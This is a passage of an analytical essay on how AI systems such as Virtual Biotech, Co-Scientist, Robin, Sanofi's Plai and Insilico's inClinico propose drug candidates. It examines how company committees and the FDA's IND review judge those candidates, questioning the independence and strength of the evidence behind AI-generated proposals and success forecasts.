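The pattern is biologically plausible, because a drug whose target is active in only one type of cell has fewer places to do harm. But other differences between the drugs could also produce it. Many older chemotherapies act on proteins that all dividing cells need, and they cause a lot of side effects. Comparing them with newer antibodies that recognise one kind of blood cell would make specific targets look safer, even if much of the difference came from the type of drug or the severity of the disease.

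Trials of the same target also aren't independent. Once one drug succeeds against a target, other companies run dozens of trials against it, and each is counted separately even though together they may reflect a single biological fact. A careful analysis would compare drugs of the same type, for similar diseases and from the same period, and would group trials by target. Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives the three effects without confidence intervals or a list of controls. Business Today reports that the pattern appeared in cancer and in brain, heart, kidney and lung conditions, so the mix of diseases is less likely to explain all of it.

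The number of features the agents tried matters too. If they had tested 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold, about five would have looked significant by chance. The best protection is to settle the definition of the score now, apply it to drugs entering Phase 1, and wait for the results. On its website, Stanford calls the trial analysis retrospective and describes the system's outputs as hypotheses that need further testing.

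### A candidate and a criterion from one system

For rentosertib, Insilico's software ranked the targets, but people set the filters and the chemistry requirements. Virtual Biotech can propose a treatment and also produce the evidence for the standard a committee might use to judge it.

Zou told Chan that the precision of the attack by the system's proposed cancer drug was directly linked to the finding that cell-specific targets do better. The proposal and the finding came from the same system, as with Insilico's TNIK ranking and ageing study, but a committee could count them as two separate reasons to proceed, one from the biology of the tumour and one from the history of drug development. If the system's single-cell data misrepresent where a gene is active, the gene could receive a high specificity score and also look like a good target in the tumour.

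A company could separate them at modest cost. It could ask people who had not seen the proposal to define the criterion, or have a second group calculate the scores from different tissue data. It could also apply the criterion to rejected targets. If most of those also pass, then passing is only weak evidence for the chosen target.

The system can also affect decisions to stop. Zhang and colleagues had it analyse a terminated trial of the antibody vixarelimab for ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Vixarelimab blocks OSMRβ, part of a receptor that carries inflammatory signals. The agents suggested that related signals could still get through by other routes and proposed using a biological marker to choose patients for a future trial.

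That may be right, but people can devise a theory about which patients might have benefited from almost any failed drug, and an agent can produce such theories very easily. A sponsor that uses the same trial data to find the marker and to support it has not tested the idea. A committee considering whether to reopen a programme would need results from patients whose data were not used to generate the explanation.

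### The B7-H3 proposal

The proposed cancer drug targets B7-H3, a protein found in several types of tumour. According to Spider's Web, Virtual Biotech received B7-H3 as its starting point and had to judge whether the protein would make a good target in lung cancer. The agents did not pick it from among all human genes.

The agents combined genetic data, gene activity in single cells, maps of where cells sit in tumour tissue, and clinical records. They found that B7-H3 was highly active in fibroblasts, the connective-tissue cells around a tumour. The agents inferred that these fibroblasts were helping to suppress the immune response, based on how they appeared to interact with nearby immune cells. They then proposed an antibody-drug conjugate, in which an antibody attaches to cells carrying a chosen protein and delivers a toxic drug to them. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents also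 identified the strategy's main liabilities and ways to differentiate it.

Virtual Biotech's proposal is a strategy that many different candidates could fit, so a toxicologist would have nothing to test yet. To have a candidate, a sponsor would have to choose a particular antibody, a toxic payload and a chemical link between them, and each choice affects how much of the payload escapes into healthy tissue. Chan writes that the agents "created" the conjugate, but Spider's Web is more careful and points out that the system did not produce a drug.

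The proposal attracted attention because a drug company seemed to confirm it. According to Business Today, the agents used only information available before January 2025, and in August 2025 an established company "independently developed" the same broad strategy. Its drug then received the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation, which speeds up development when early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Business Today reports that the Stanford team called this independent validation.

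The chronology can't be right, because a company needs results from patients to get the designation. The drug must have entered trials well before August 2025. The Stanford Daily names the company as Merck, and Spider's Web describes the drug as a B7-H3 conjugate with promising results in small-cell lung cancer. These details match ifinatamab deruxtecan, which the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo developed. Merck became a partner on the drug in October 2023. Daiichi Sankyo had settled on the strategy by 2019, when it began the first trial in people, and the FDA granted the designation in August 2025.

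Other groups had also published or pursued the idea. *Tumor-derived biomarkers predict efficacy of B7H3 antibody-drug conjugate treatment* (Agarwal, Hurt and Kelly, 2023) reports on such a drug in models of advanced prostate cancer. In August 2024 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to another B7-H3 conjugate, from GSK, also for small-cell lung cancer. By early 2026 more than 60 B7-H3 programmes existed worldwide, about 24 of them at the clinical stage, according to *B7-H3 (CD276)*, a web page by ACROBiosystems, which sells laboratory materials to such programmes.

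So the January 2025 cutoff doesn't show that the agents reasoned their way to the conjugate from the tumour data. They may well have, but the fact that a company had the same idea doesn't show it, because the idea was already in the trial registries and journals before the cutoff. The answer should have appeared only afterwards, as in Insilico's time machine test. Any such cutoff also requires a model trained before that date, because restricting the databases doesn't remove what a language model learned in training.

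Chan dates the agents' proposal to late 2024, but she writes that Zou got the idea for Virtual Biotech from a virtual lab launched in 2025, so late 2024 is more likely the date of the data than of the agents' work.

The result is a rediscovery, which still has some value. Given a target and a large amount of data, the system arrived at a treatment that experienced companies consider worth testing. An absurd recommendation would have failed this test. But it is one case, and the developers supplied the target. A stronger test would be to give the agents a long list of targets, including some whose drugs later failed, and check whether they rank the successes above the failures.

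If ifinatamab deruxtecan succeeded, that would not confirm the agents' reasoning about fibroblasts either. The conjugate can directly kill cancer cells that carry B7-H3, so it could work even if the fibroblasts have no important effect on immunity. Chan reports that the Stanford team is not pursuing B7-H3 further because companies are already commercialising it. Business Today reports that the team plans laboratory tests of other targets from the system, which should be more informative.

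### Choosing among an agent's suggestions

Scientists at Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, had already made molecules designed by the Virtual Lab, Virtual Biotech's predecessor, and tested them in the laboratory. The Virtual Lab's agents designed 92 nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, to attach to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. Two attached well to both the newer variants and the original virus.

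People contributed only about 1% of the content generated in that project, according to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. That figure greatly understates their influence, because a scientist can decide the course of the project with a few words, such as "test these and drop the rest." John Pak, who led the laboratory side, told The Stanford Daily that the agents lacked information about his team's equipment and interests, so the scientists had to choose which recommendations to follow.

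This selection is an informal gate. It also makes the system's record hard to judge, because the published success rate depends on both the agents and the scientists. If experts test only suggestions they already find plausible, the hits partly reflect the experts' knowledge. To measure what the selection adds, a laboratory would have to test some suggestions its scientists rejected.

### Co-Scientist against one expert

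Google's Co-Scientist produces research hypotheses for a goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Some of its agents generate ideas, others criticise them, and the system compares the ideas in a tournament and improves the winners. The scientist can add ideas or comments along the way. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes the goal as building a collaborator for scientists rather than automating discovery.

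Gary Peltz, a physician and geneticist at Stanford, tried Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue replaces healthy liver. He asked it about drugs that change which genes are active by acting on DNA or the proteins that package it. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of drug, and Peltz chose two others from his knowledge of the field. His laboratory then tested all five on organoids (tiny three-dimensional clusters of human liver cells) treated with a protein that provokes scarring.

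Two of the three drugs the system chose reduced the scarring without obvious harm to the cells, but neither of Peltz's choices did. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which the FDA had approved years earlier for a form of lymphoma.

This is a better test than the B7-H3 comparison because the result came from living cells and could have gone against the system. Peltz also had little reason to bias the experiment against his own choices. But the sample is only five drugs. If two of them work and it makes no difference who chose them, there are ten possible pairs, and in three of those both drugs come from the system's list. A result this favourable to Co-Scientist would happen by chance 30% of the time.

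The test compared the system with only one expert, which would limit the result even if the system had won by much more. Another liver specialist might have chosen vorinostat, because researchers had been studying the effects of its drug class on liver scarring since the 1990s. That history makes the finding less novel but easier for a reviewer to check.

Peltz set the question, chose the comparison drugs, ran the laboratory and interpreted the results with his colleagues. The system only made suggestions. If it had been wrong about all three drugs, the organoid tests would have shown this before anyone proposed giving the drugs to a patient.

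### Robin and ripasudil

Robin does more of the work. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes it as automating "the intellectual steps of discovery", from background research to experimental design. Robin also analyses the data, using an agent called Finch.

FutureHouse's researchers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. Robin read the literature and proposed helping the cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer behind the light-sensing cells. These cells swallow and digest worn-out material that the light-sensing cells shed, but do this less well as the disease develops. Robin suggested measuring the swallowing in a dish and ranked existing drugs that might increase it.

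People turned Robin's outlines into working laboratory procedures and carried out the experiments. They treated retinal cells with a first set of drugs and measured how much material the cells took up using flow cytometry, which passes cells one at a time through a laser beam. Finch analysed the measurements and found that Y-27632 increased the uptake. This compound blocks Rho kinase, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

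Robin then proposed an experiment to find out why. The researchers measured gene activity in treated cells, and Finch's analysis pointed to ABCA1, a gene whose protein pumps fats out of cells. Robin also used the first results to propose a second set of drugs, including ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker. The researchers tested these too, and ripasudil performed best. Doctors in Japan already prescribed it as eye drops for glaucoma.

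Robin therefore chose the experiments, people ran them and Finch interpreted the results first. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts later worked through the same raw data and confirmed Finch's conclusions. This check is valuable because analysing flow cytometry data involves judging which signals come from healthy cells and which from debris. It is also fairly independent if the analysts reached their conclusions without seeing Finch's.

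Even if both analyses are correct, they can't show whether Robin chose the right experiment. The drug could still be useless if making cells swallow more material doesn't slow the loss of sight. Macular degeneration develops over years in an ageing eye, while the cells in the dish were exposed to the drug only briefly. A reviewer would need someone to question the link between the measurement and the disease, which in this project came from Robin's reading of the literature.

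FutureHouse presented ripasudil, a Rho kinase blocker, as a new proposal for dry macular degeneration. The idea was less new than this suggests, because scientists had already studied Rho kinase blockers in the retina and used one of them, Y-27632, when growing retinal pigment cells.

### Who would approve a trial

| | Virtual Biotech, B7-H3 | Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Robin, macular degeneration |
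|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the problem | Stanford team, including the target | Peltz | FutureHouse researchers |
| Who proposed the treatment | Agents | Agents (three drugs), Peltz (two) | Agents |
| Who ran the experiments | Nobody | Peltz's laboratory | Researchers |
| Who interpreted the results | Agents, with experts rechecking selected findings across the project | Peltz and colleagues | Finch, with human analysts rechecking |
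| Most advanced test of the proposal | Comparison with an existing drug | Human liver organoids | Human retinal cells |

The published work on these three proposals ends before any trial, and it is unclear whether one has begun since. Patients have received B7-H3 conjugates, but Virtual Biotech was not involved. Companies such as Daiichi Sankyo decided to develop those drugs, and regulators and ethics committees allowed the trials.

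Vorinostat and ripasudil could reach a trial sooner than a new molecule because people have already taken them. A committee would have patient safety records produced without the help of any research agent. In the United States, a trial of a drug already sold there can sometimes proceed without an IND. Among other conditions, the sponsor must not intend the trial to support a new use on the label, and the dose, route and patients must not significantly increase the risk. An ethics committee must still approve the trial. The exemption would be hard to justify for a trial of vorinostat, a cancer drug that can lower blood counts, in people with damaged livers. It would not cover ripasudil if the FDA has not approved the drug for any use.

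The existing safety records also have gaps. Ripasudil's safety data come mainly from eye drops that treat the front of the eye, while macular degeneration damages the retina at the back. If drops don't deliver enough of the drug to the retina, a sponsor might have to inject it into the eye, and years of data on drops would be of little use in judging the risks of injection.

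## AstraZeneca and Sanofi: how companies decide which candidates advance

A proposal like Robin's can become a medicine only if someone pays for trials. At a drug company, a committee decides whether each candidate is worth the money, and outsiders rarely learn its reasons. AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company, has published the categories it uses to judge candidates, along with its success rates before and after it adopted them. Its French competitor Sanofi has described a newer arrangement, in which the committee's meeting starts with an AI agent's assessment.

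### Five questions about one candidate

AstraZeneca's drugs failed more often than the industry average in the years before 2011, when the company revised its research strategy. Its researchers reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and grouped the causes of success and failure under five headings, known as the 5R framework. Each heading begins with "right", and they cover the drug's target, the tissue it must reach, its safety, the patients it suits and its commercial potential. A committee can ask for evidence under each heading and write down beforehand how much would be enough.

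Suppose an AI system has designed a pill for chronic kidney disease. The pill blocks an enzyme that seems to drive scarring in the kidney. (The candidate and its numbers are invented, and real thresholds vary with the disease.)

The right target requires strong evidence linking it to the disease, according to *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma*, a review that summarises the framework. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Target discovery at AstraZeneca* emphasises genetic evidence and laboratory models whose results carry over to people. The candidate passes because people born with a weak version of the enzyme's gene develop kidney failure less often, a pattern that appears in two countries' health records. This evidence is also fairly independent of the AI system, because the records existed before the system proposed anything.

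The "right tissue" criterion requires enough of the drug to reach the place where it should act. The team calculated that the drug must reach 40 nanomolar in the kidney to block most of the enzyme. Measurements in rats and dogs suggest that a daily dose of 50 milligrams would keep the level in people above 60 nanomolar. The candidate passes for now, and Phase 1 will test the prediction.

"Right safety" requires a clear margin between the effective dose and the harmful dose. The team must also look for effects on proteins other than the target, damage to DNA and harmful breakdown products. In dogs, the highest dose that left the liver unharmed produced three times the blood exposure expected in patients. The committee had asked for a tenfold margin, so the candidate fails.

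The committee could send the molecule back to the chemists, or accept the narrower margin if the liver damage is reversible and a blood test detects it early. Because the members set the threshold before seeing the dog study, they would have to explain the exception. Without a threshold, a margin of three might have looked acceptable.

The right patient is the one most likely to benefit. Suppose the enzyme is overactive in only 30% of people with the disease, and the pill slows their loss of kidney function by 40% but doesn't help anyone else. In a trial open to everyone, the average benefit would be 12%. The number of participants needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so this trial would need about eleven times as many people as one restricted to people with the overactive enzyme. The candidate passes only if the team has a reliable test for the overactive enzyme.

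That test also cuts the potential market by 70%, which counts against the candidate under the last heading, commercial potential. Any sales forecast at this stage is for a market that may be ten years away. AstraZeneca has warned against relying too heavily on such forecasts, according to *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products*.

Stopping a candidate until the team has dealt with a serious failure under any one heading makes more sense than averaging the five scores, since strong genetic evidence does not widen a narrow safety margin. A committee that used the average might still advance this pill, because its results are good under most headings. According to *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, AstraZeneca also prepares written assessments of each drug's benefits and risks, which inform decisions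 about funding the next phase. These assessments let later reviewers see which weaknesses the company knew about when it went ahead.

### From 4% to 19%

AstraZeneca reported in 2018 that its success rate from candidate nomination to the end of Phase 3 had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. *Big Pharma Productivity Frameworks*, an article originally posted on LinkedIn, gives a later figure of 23%, compared with an industry average of 14%. The 23% figure is second-hand and warrants caution.

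The rise is large, but the 5R framework may not account for most of it. AstraZeneca changed many things in the same period, including how it validated targets, modelled drug levels in the body, chose patients and assessed safety. It also began using more human-based laboratory models such as organoids. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper on why drugs fail, argues that because these changes happened together, it is impossible to tell from the figures how much animal testing contributed. The same reasoning applies to the framework as a whole.

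The dates are also a problem, because a drug usually takes more than five years to get from nomination to the end of Phase 3. Most of the drugs that completed Phase 3 between 2012 and 2016 must therefore have been nominated before AstraZeneca adopted the framework. The framework could have improved later decisions about those drugs, such as which patients to enrol, but not the decision to nominate them.

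AstraZeneca also started from an unusually bad period. Companies tend to reform after a run of failures, and some of the recovery that follows would probably have happened without the reform.

A success rate also depends on how many candidates a company nominates. In a hypothetical example, a company that nominates 100 candidates and succeeds with 4% gets four drugs, and one that nominates 21 and succeeds with 19% also gets about four. The second company has saved a great deal of money and exposed fewer people to drugs that don't work. But it has not found more medicines, and a strict committee may have rejected some good ones.

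BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that AstraZeneca's data mainly cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they show little about how the framework performs when the biology is new. This is the most important objection for AI-designed drugs, because AI companies often look for new biology on purpose, as Insilico did when it filtered its targets for novelty. With a new target, the committee may have little evidence under the first heading beyond the system's own analysis.

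AstraZeneca later added a sixth R, the right culture. According to *In Vitro Cancer Models*, the company's review had found that teams made worse decisions when they worked to meet numerical goals for advancing projects and paid too little attention to the biology.

### Why weak candidates survive

In *Accepting R&D Failure*, published in The Medicine Maker, Dennis Lendrem recalls a 1990 meeting about whether to file an IND for his company's newest drug candidate. Lendrem was then a drug industry researcher. The data looked poor, and attendees debated whether to run another toxicity study first. Some wanted to file immediately because the study would delay the filing and might produce more bad results. The company also had a quota of INDs to file that year. Lendrem thought it should either run the study or drop the drug.

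The people who wanted to file did not want to look for evidence of harm because they might find it. The file could give too favourable a picture without anyone falsifying anything, and a regulator or ethics committee could not have read a study that the company never ran.

Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, argue that the main obstacles to stopping projects early are behavioural and organisational. One is the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue because of money already spent. Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a drug, the next trial will cost $40 million, and its expected return is $25 million. The company should stop, because the $80 million is gone either way and the trial would lose another $15 million on average. Stopping is still hard because someone has to admit that the $80 million is lost.

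Career incentives also favor advancing candidates. A scientist who gets a drug into Phase 2 can claim an achievement, while one who stops it has often ended a project colleagues spent years on. If the drug fails three years later, the people who advanced it may have moved to other jobs. Peck and colleagues therefore want companies to reward good decisions whatever their outcome, abandon progression targets or tie them to quality, and make staff aware of what else the money could have bought. They also want staff to learn how their early decisions turned out.

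*终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, a commentary reposted on a Chinese virology forum by ipsvirus (2015), objects that weak candidates are hard to recognise in advance. The first statin did not work in its first animal model, Prozac failed its first Phase 2 trial, and the first proton pump inhibitor tested in people was too toxic. Each belonged to a class of drugs that became very successful, and a company that stopped every project at its first bad result would have lost them.

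This is a serious objection to automatic rules, but it doesn't justify the decision Lendrem's colleagues wanted. The developers of those drugs found reasons to continue despite bad results, whereas his colleagues wanted to avoid getting the results at all.

### When a company has only one drug

The pressure to continue should be greatest at a company with a single candidate, because dropping that candidate may mean closing the company. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) tested this in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, using 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies that had many products with early-stage companies that had not yet successfully developed one.

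In Guedj and Scharfstein's model, a company should run a Phase 2 trial if pX − I ≥ A, where p is the chance of success, X is what the drug would be worth if it succeeded, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. Managers of a one-drug company also benefit personally from continuing, for example by keeping their jobs. With this private benefit, b, included, the managers continue if pX − I + b ≥ A.

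Suppose a trial costs $23.5 million, the average for Phase 2 in a study they cite, success would be worth $300 million, and the drug could be sold today for $5 million. The company should continue if the chance of success is at least 9.5%. If continuing is worth $15 million to the managers, they will continue at any chance above 4.5%. Optimism has the same effect in the model, so managers who continue below 9.5% may sincerely believe in the drug.

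Guedj and Scharfstein found the pattern that the model predicts:

| Type of company | Phase 1 drugs that entered Phase 2 within two years | Phase 2 patients whose tumours shrank | Phase 2 drugs that entered Phase 3 within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 45.3% | 12% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage | 61.4% | 6% | 13.6% |
| Early-stage with large cash reserves | 75.6% | 4% | 3.2% |

In the last row, only one of the 31 drugs that cash-rich early-stage companies took into Phase 2 reached Phase 3. With so few drugs, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, which is still only half the rate for established companies. A company short of cash has to persuade investors to fund its next trial, and they can refuse, while a cash-rich company can continue without asking them.

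But lenient gates cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying the percentages suggests that about 16% of the drugs that entered Phase 1 at established companies would reach Phase 3, compared with about 8% at early-stage companies. If the drugs had been equally good at the start, a more lenient gate after Phase 1 would have passed every drug that a strict gate would have, plus some others, so at least as many should have reached Phase 3. The early-stage companies' drugs were therefore probably weaker from the beginning, or the companies were worse at running trials or paying for Phase 3.

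Guedj and Scharfstein discuss an earlier study that attributed a similar pattern to large companies' greater experience with trials. Companies also choose which drugs enter trials, partly for commercial reasons. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which compares established and biotech companies, treats that selection as central to any fair comparison. The effect of cash is harder to explain by experience or weak drugs alone, so the incentive explanation is more convincing.

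Guedj's *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance* examined 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large companies, which were developing 447 of them under contract with the smaller companies that discovered them. The large companies were less selective about the contracted drugs than about their own, continuing them more often even though the contracted drugs succeeded less often. Guedj suggests that the contracts made it harder to change plans.

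Both studies end in the early 2000s, before any company had an AI-designed candidate in trials. But many AI drug companies are small, depend on a few drugs, and often develop them with larger partners. A partner's decision to continue may therefore be weaker evidence for a drug than it appears, especially if the companies signed the contract years earlier.

### The agent that gives its opinion first

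At Sanofi, an AI agent opens the drug development committee's meetings by advising whether a drug is ready to move into the next phase, according to *Sanofi CEO* (Hudson, 2026), an opinion article Paul Hudson wrote while he was the company's chief executive. The agent compares the drug with others in development and with other uses of Sanofi's money. Semafor's *How Paul Hudson runs Sanofi’s AI ‘Fight Club’* had reported the practice earlier.

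The agent, called Plai, draws on more than a billion data points from across the company, according to Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain* (2026). It predicts what a programme will cost, how quickly its trials will enrol patients and how likely it is to succeed. Committee members can ask it what would happen if they changed the plan. It can recommend speeding up a strong drug or halting one that seems unlikely to work or faces too much competition.

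Plai makes recommendations to the people who decide. Sanofi's policy is to keep "humans always in the loop", which matches the phrase's usual meaning if the committee must approve each step. Helen Merianos, who runs the company's research strategy and portfolio management, compares the agent to a colleague in an empty chair whom the others can debate. She acknowledges it is only as good as its training data.

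The public evidence shows that Sanofi uses the agent, but not whether the agent helps. Neither Hudson nor Sanofi gives figures for how accurate the agent's predictions have been, how often the committee overrules it, or whether the committee's decisions have improved. Sanofi says Plai forecast how its Phase 3 trials in atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema, would progress, but it doesn't compare those forecasts with what happened.

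Merianos says that research discussions used to focus on validating the data, and that automation now handles this so the committee can concentrate on strategy. That change is attractive, but discussing the data also gave the committee a chance to catch errors. If the committee has stopped checking the inputs, somebody else must check them before the meeting, and the committee needs to know who did and what they found.

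Members who hear the agent's confident assessment first may adjust their own views towards it without noticing, particularly if they are prone to automation bias. Sanofi could reduce this risk with little effort by having each member write down a recommendation and an estimated chance of success before the agent gives its own. The company would then also have a record of how the members' judgements compare with the agent's.

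### Can software predict which trials will succeed?

Insilico has published more evidence about a similar tool. Its inClinico software estimates whether a drug will progress from Phase 2 to Phase 3, the step at which most drugs usually fail. Separate components score the trial's design, the choice of target and the criteria for enrolling patients, and the software combines these into an overall score, according to Clinical Research News' *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem* (2023). Insilico trained it on more than 55,000 Phase 2 trials.

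Clinical Research News reports "88% overall predictive performance" in prospective validation, which is misleading because the figure is an area under the curve of 0.88, not the share of predictions that were right. If you picked one successful trial and one failed trial at random, the software would give the successful one the higher score 88% of the time.

The test was also only quasi-prospective, as Insilico's Alex Aliper and colleagues say in their 2023 paper in *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics*. Like the company's time machine test for targets, it used older data for training and newer outcomes for testing, so information about the newer trials could still leak in, for example through a recent article about the target.

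The same paper also includes a truly prospective test, in which Insilico published forecasts for several Phase 2 trials before the results were known. For the trials that later reported results, 79% of the forecasts were correct. This test is more convincing because nobody could have adjusted the forecasts afterwards, but it is small. If 14 trials had reported results, for example, 11 correct forecasts would give 79%, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 95%.

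If 30% of Phase 2 drugs advance, someone who predicted failure every time would be right 70% of the time. An accuracy of 79% is only nine percentage points better than that. A committee would learn more from how often drugs succeeded when the software gave them a 60% chance of success.

It is unclear whether anyone outside Insilico has repeated the test. Two more recent reviews, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* and *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, describe inClinico alongside other predictors and give scores for several of them. The scores are hard to compare because the developers used different data and measures.

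One of these predictors, HINT, had F1 scores of 0.665 in Phase 1, 0.620 in Phase 2 and 0.847 in Phase 3. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of real successes that the model found. The Phase 3 score is less impressive if most of the trials in the test succeeded, because a model that always predicts success would score 0.82 on a test where 70% of trials succeed.

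These models may also learn from poor decisions, because a drug moves from one phase to the next when a committee decides to advance it, and the committee may have had poor reasons. A model trained on the companies that Guedj and Scharfstein studied could learn that drugs from cash-rich start-ups are very likely to enter Phase 2. That prediction would be accurate, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which drugs to advance. A company may also abandon an effective drug because a competitor got there first, and the model would learn to count that drug as a failure.

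Another model in the second review relied partly on the sponsor's history and prior approvals. Experienced companies may well run better trials, so this can improve a forecast. But the sponsor's history doesn't help a company's committee decide which of its own drugs to advance, because it is the same for all of them.

### An adviser without a career

The best argument for using software in these decisions is that it isn't subject to the pressures people face to protect their jobs, justify years of work on a project or fill a quota. Nobody at Lendrem's 1990 meeting had much reason to estimate how much the company would lose if the toxicity problem emerged later, but software like Plai could have done so. It also compares each drug with other uses of the money, which is part of what Peck and colleagues recommended. It might make stopping a project easier too, because a manager can cite the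 forecast without appearing to blame the project team.

But the agent helps least at companies with only one drug, where the incentives are worst. It has no other drugs to compare that one with, and managers can ignore advice that would put them out of work. An adviser would do more good there if it reported to the board or the investors. At a large company like Sanofi, the incentive problem is milder and the agent has many drugs to compare.

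Software can also reflect people's incentives, even though it has none itself. It may learn from past decisions by ambitious managers, or take its enrolment estimates from a project team that wants its drug to advance. The agent's perspective is therefore only as objective as its data, although Merianos calls it "completely data-driven, objective".

The more serious risk is that the adviser shares data and errors with the system that generated the candidate. Sanofi uses AI to choose targets, design molecules and model their effects before human trials, and Hudson credits it with helping to find ten new targets in a year. The French AI company Owkin is building further agents for Sanofi. Their platform combines patient data with biological models and covers work from early discovery to clinical development, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review. If a flaw in the patient data made a gene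 look important, one agent might choose it as a target and another might then rate the resulting drug as likely to succeed. The committee could mistake the agents' agreement for independent confirmation.

Sanofi has not explained how much of the data behind its discovery tools also feeds Plai, so shared data is a risk to check for rather than a known fault. Plai's estimates of time and cost are probably fairly independent of the discovery tools, because how fast a clinic in Poland enrols patients has almost nothing to do with which system designed the drug. But its estimate of the chance of success depends on whether the target matters in the disease, and the data on that question could overlap heavily.

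The overlap is clearer at Insilico. Its target-finding software and inClinico both analyse molecular data and published text, and the company markets inClinico to investors for licensing decisions. An investor who used inClinico to assess one of Insilico's own candidates would be relying on software from the company selling the drug.

A shared forecasting algorithm could also spread the same error across the industry. Hudson told McKinsey Quarterly that if Sanofi and a partner develop an algorithm that improves forecasting, he wants every company to be able to use it. More users might find more of its faults. But a drug that one company wrongly drops may now be picked up by another whose committee judges it differently, and that becomes less likely if both committees start from the same forecast.

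A company can test for some of these problems by withholding the discovery system's scores from the agent to see whether its forecast changes, or by asking it for forecasts on old drugs that looked excellent on paper and then failed. Learning from the company's own decisions will be harder. When a committee follows the agent's advice to stop a drug, the trial never happens, and nobody finds out whether the advice was right. The most informative cases will be the drugs that the committee advances against the agent's advice, so the company should keep a careful record of them.

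## The FDA and European rules: what regulators check when AI designed the drug

A company committee can decide to fund a first-in-human trial, but the company usually needs outside permission to start it. Suppose the committee advanced the hypothetical kidney pill used earlier to illustrate AstraZeneca's framework, despite its narrow safety margin for liver damage in dogs. The company must now apply to a regulator, and neither the US nor the EU application requires a section on who or what designed the molecule.

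### What the application contains

By signing the cover sheet of an IND, the sponsor or its authorised representative commits the sponsor not to start the trial until the IND takes effect, to have an ethics board review the trial and to follow the regulations. The sheet also names the person who will monitor the trial and the people who will evaluate safety information as it arrives. Each investigator signs a separate form, confirming that they have read the investigator's brochure and promising to run or supervise the trial personally. These signatures cover the trial and its safety, and nobody has to vouch for how the company found the molecule.

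The main parts of the file are set out in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. For the kidney pill, they might look like this:

| Part of the IND | What the kidney pill's file would contain | Where the AI system could have shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| General plan | Why the company wants to test the pill in kidney disease, and the trials planned for the first year | The account of the enzyme's role in scarring |
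| Investigator's brochure | A summary of the laboratory and animal findings and the expected risks | The explanation of how the pill works, and perhaps the draft itself |
| Protocol | Doses, who can join, liver tests and conditions for stopping | The prediction of an effective dose |
| Chemistry and manufacturing | What the pill contains, how the company makes it, and its purity and stability | Very little, once the structure is fixed |
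| Pharmacology and toxicology | Effects in animals, with full tables for the main safety studies | The choice of extra tests beyond the standard ones |
| Previous human experience | Nothing yet | Nothing |

Before a Phase 1 trial, the sponsor has to explain its reasoning and give reviewers enough information to judge the risk, but it does not have to prove that the enzyme drives the disease. The FDA can request any other information it needs for the review, including records from the discovery loop, but a reviewer would first need a reason to ask for them.

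### Thirty days to find a reason to stop

FDA specialists in manufacturing, toxicology and clinical medicine read the application. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* describes a clinical hold as covering all or only some of the trials under an IND. In a Phase 1 trial, the regulations allow one on these grounds:

- the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
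- the investigators are not qualified to run it
- the brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete
- the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, but excludes men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to reproduction.

The FDA can also put a Phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if the design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's objectives.

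The kidney pill's narrow margin falls under the first ground. Reviewers might consider the risk unreasonable for healthy volunteers, who have nothing to gain, but acceptable for patients whose kidneys are failing. They could ask for a lower starting dose or more frequent liver tests. Unless people are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA is supposed to try to settle such problems with the sponsor before imposing a hold.

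The FDA can't put a Phase 1 trial on hold just because the AI system probably chose the wrong target, so a reasonably safe pill can pass even if the enzyme turns out to be irrelevant to kidney disease. That makes some sense, because trials show whether a drug works, and a regulator that stopped every doubtful idea would stop some good ones.

If thirty days pass without a hold, the trial can begin once the ethics board has approved it. The FDA often sends a letter saying the study may proceed, but the sponsor doesn't need one to begin. The absence of a hold may mean that the reviewers found no problem, that their doubts were too weak to justify a hold, or that they missed something. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because the agency keeps these files confidential and news of holds usually comes from the sponsors.

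After a hold, the sponsor can no longer treat the FDA's silence as permission to proceed. The FDA should respond within thirty days of receiving the sponsor's complete answer to its concerns, but if it misses that deadline, the sponsor must keep waiting.

### How often the FDA imposes a hold

In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within thirty days. Just over half of those became active within a year, typically after about four months. More than 95% of the year's applications were therefore allowed to proceed within about a year of submission.

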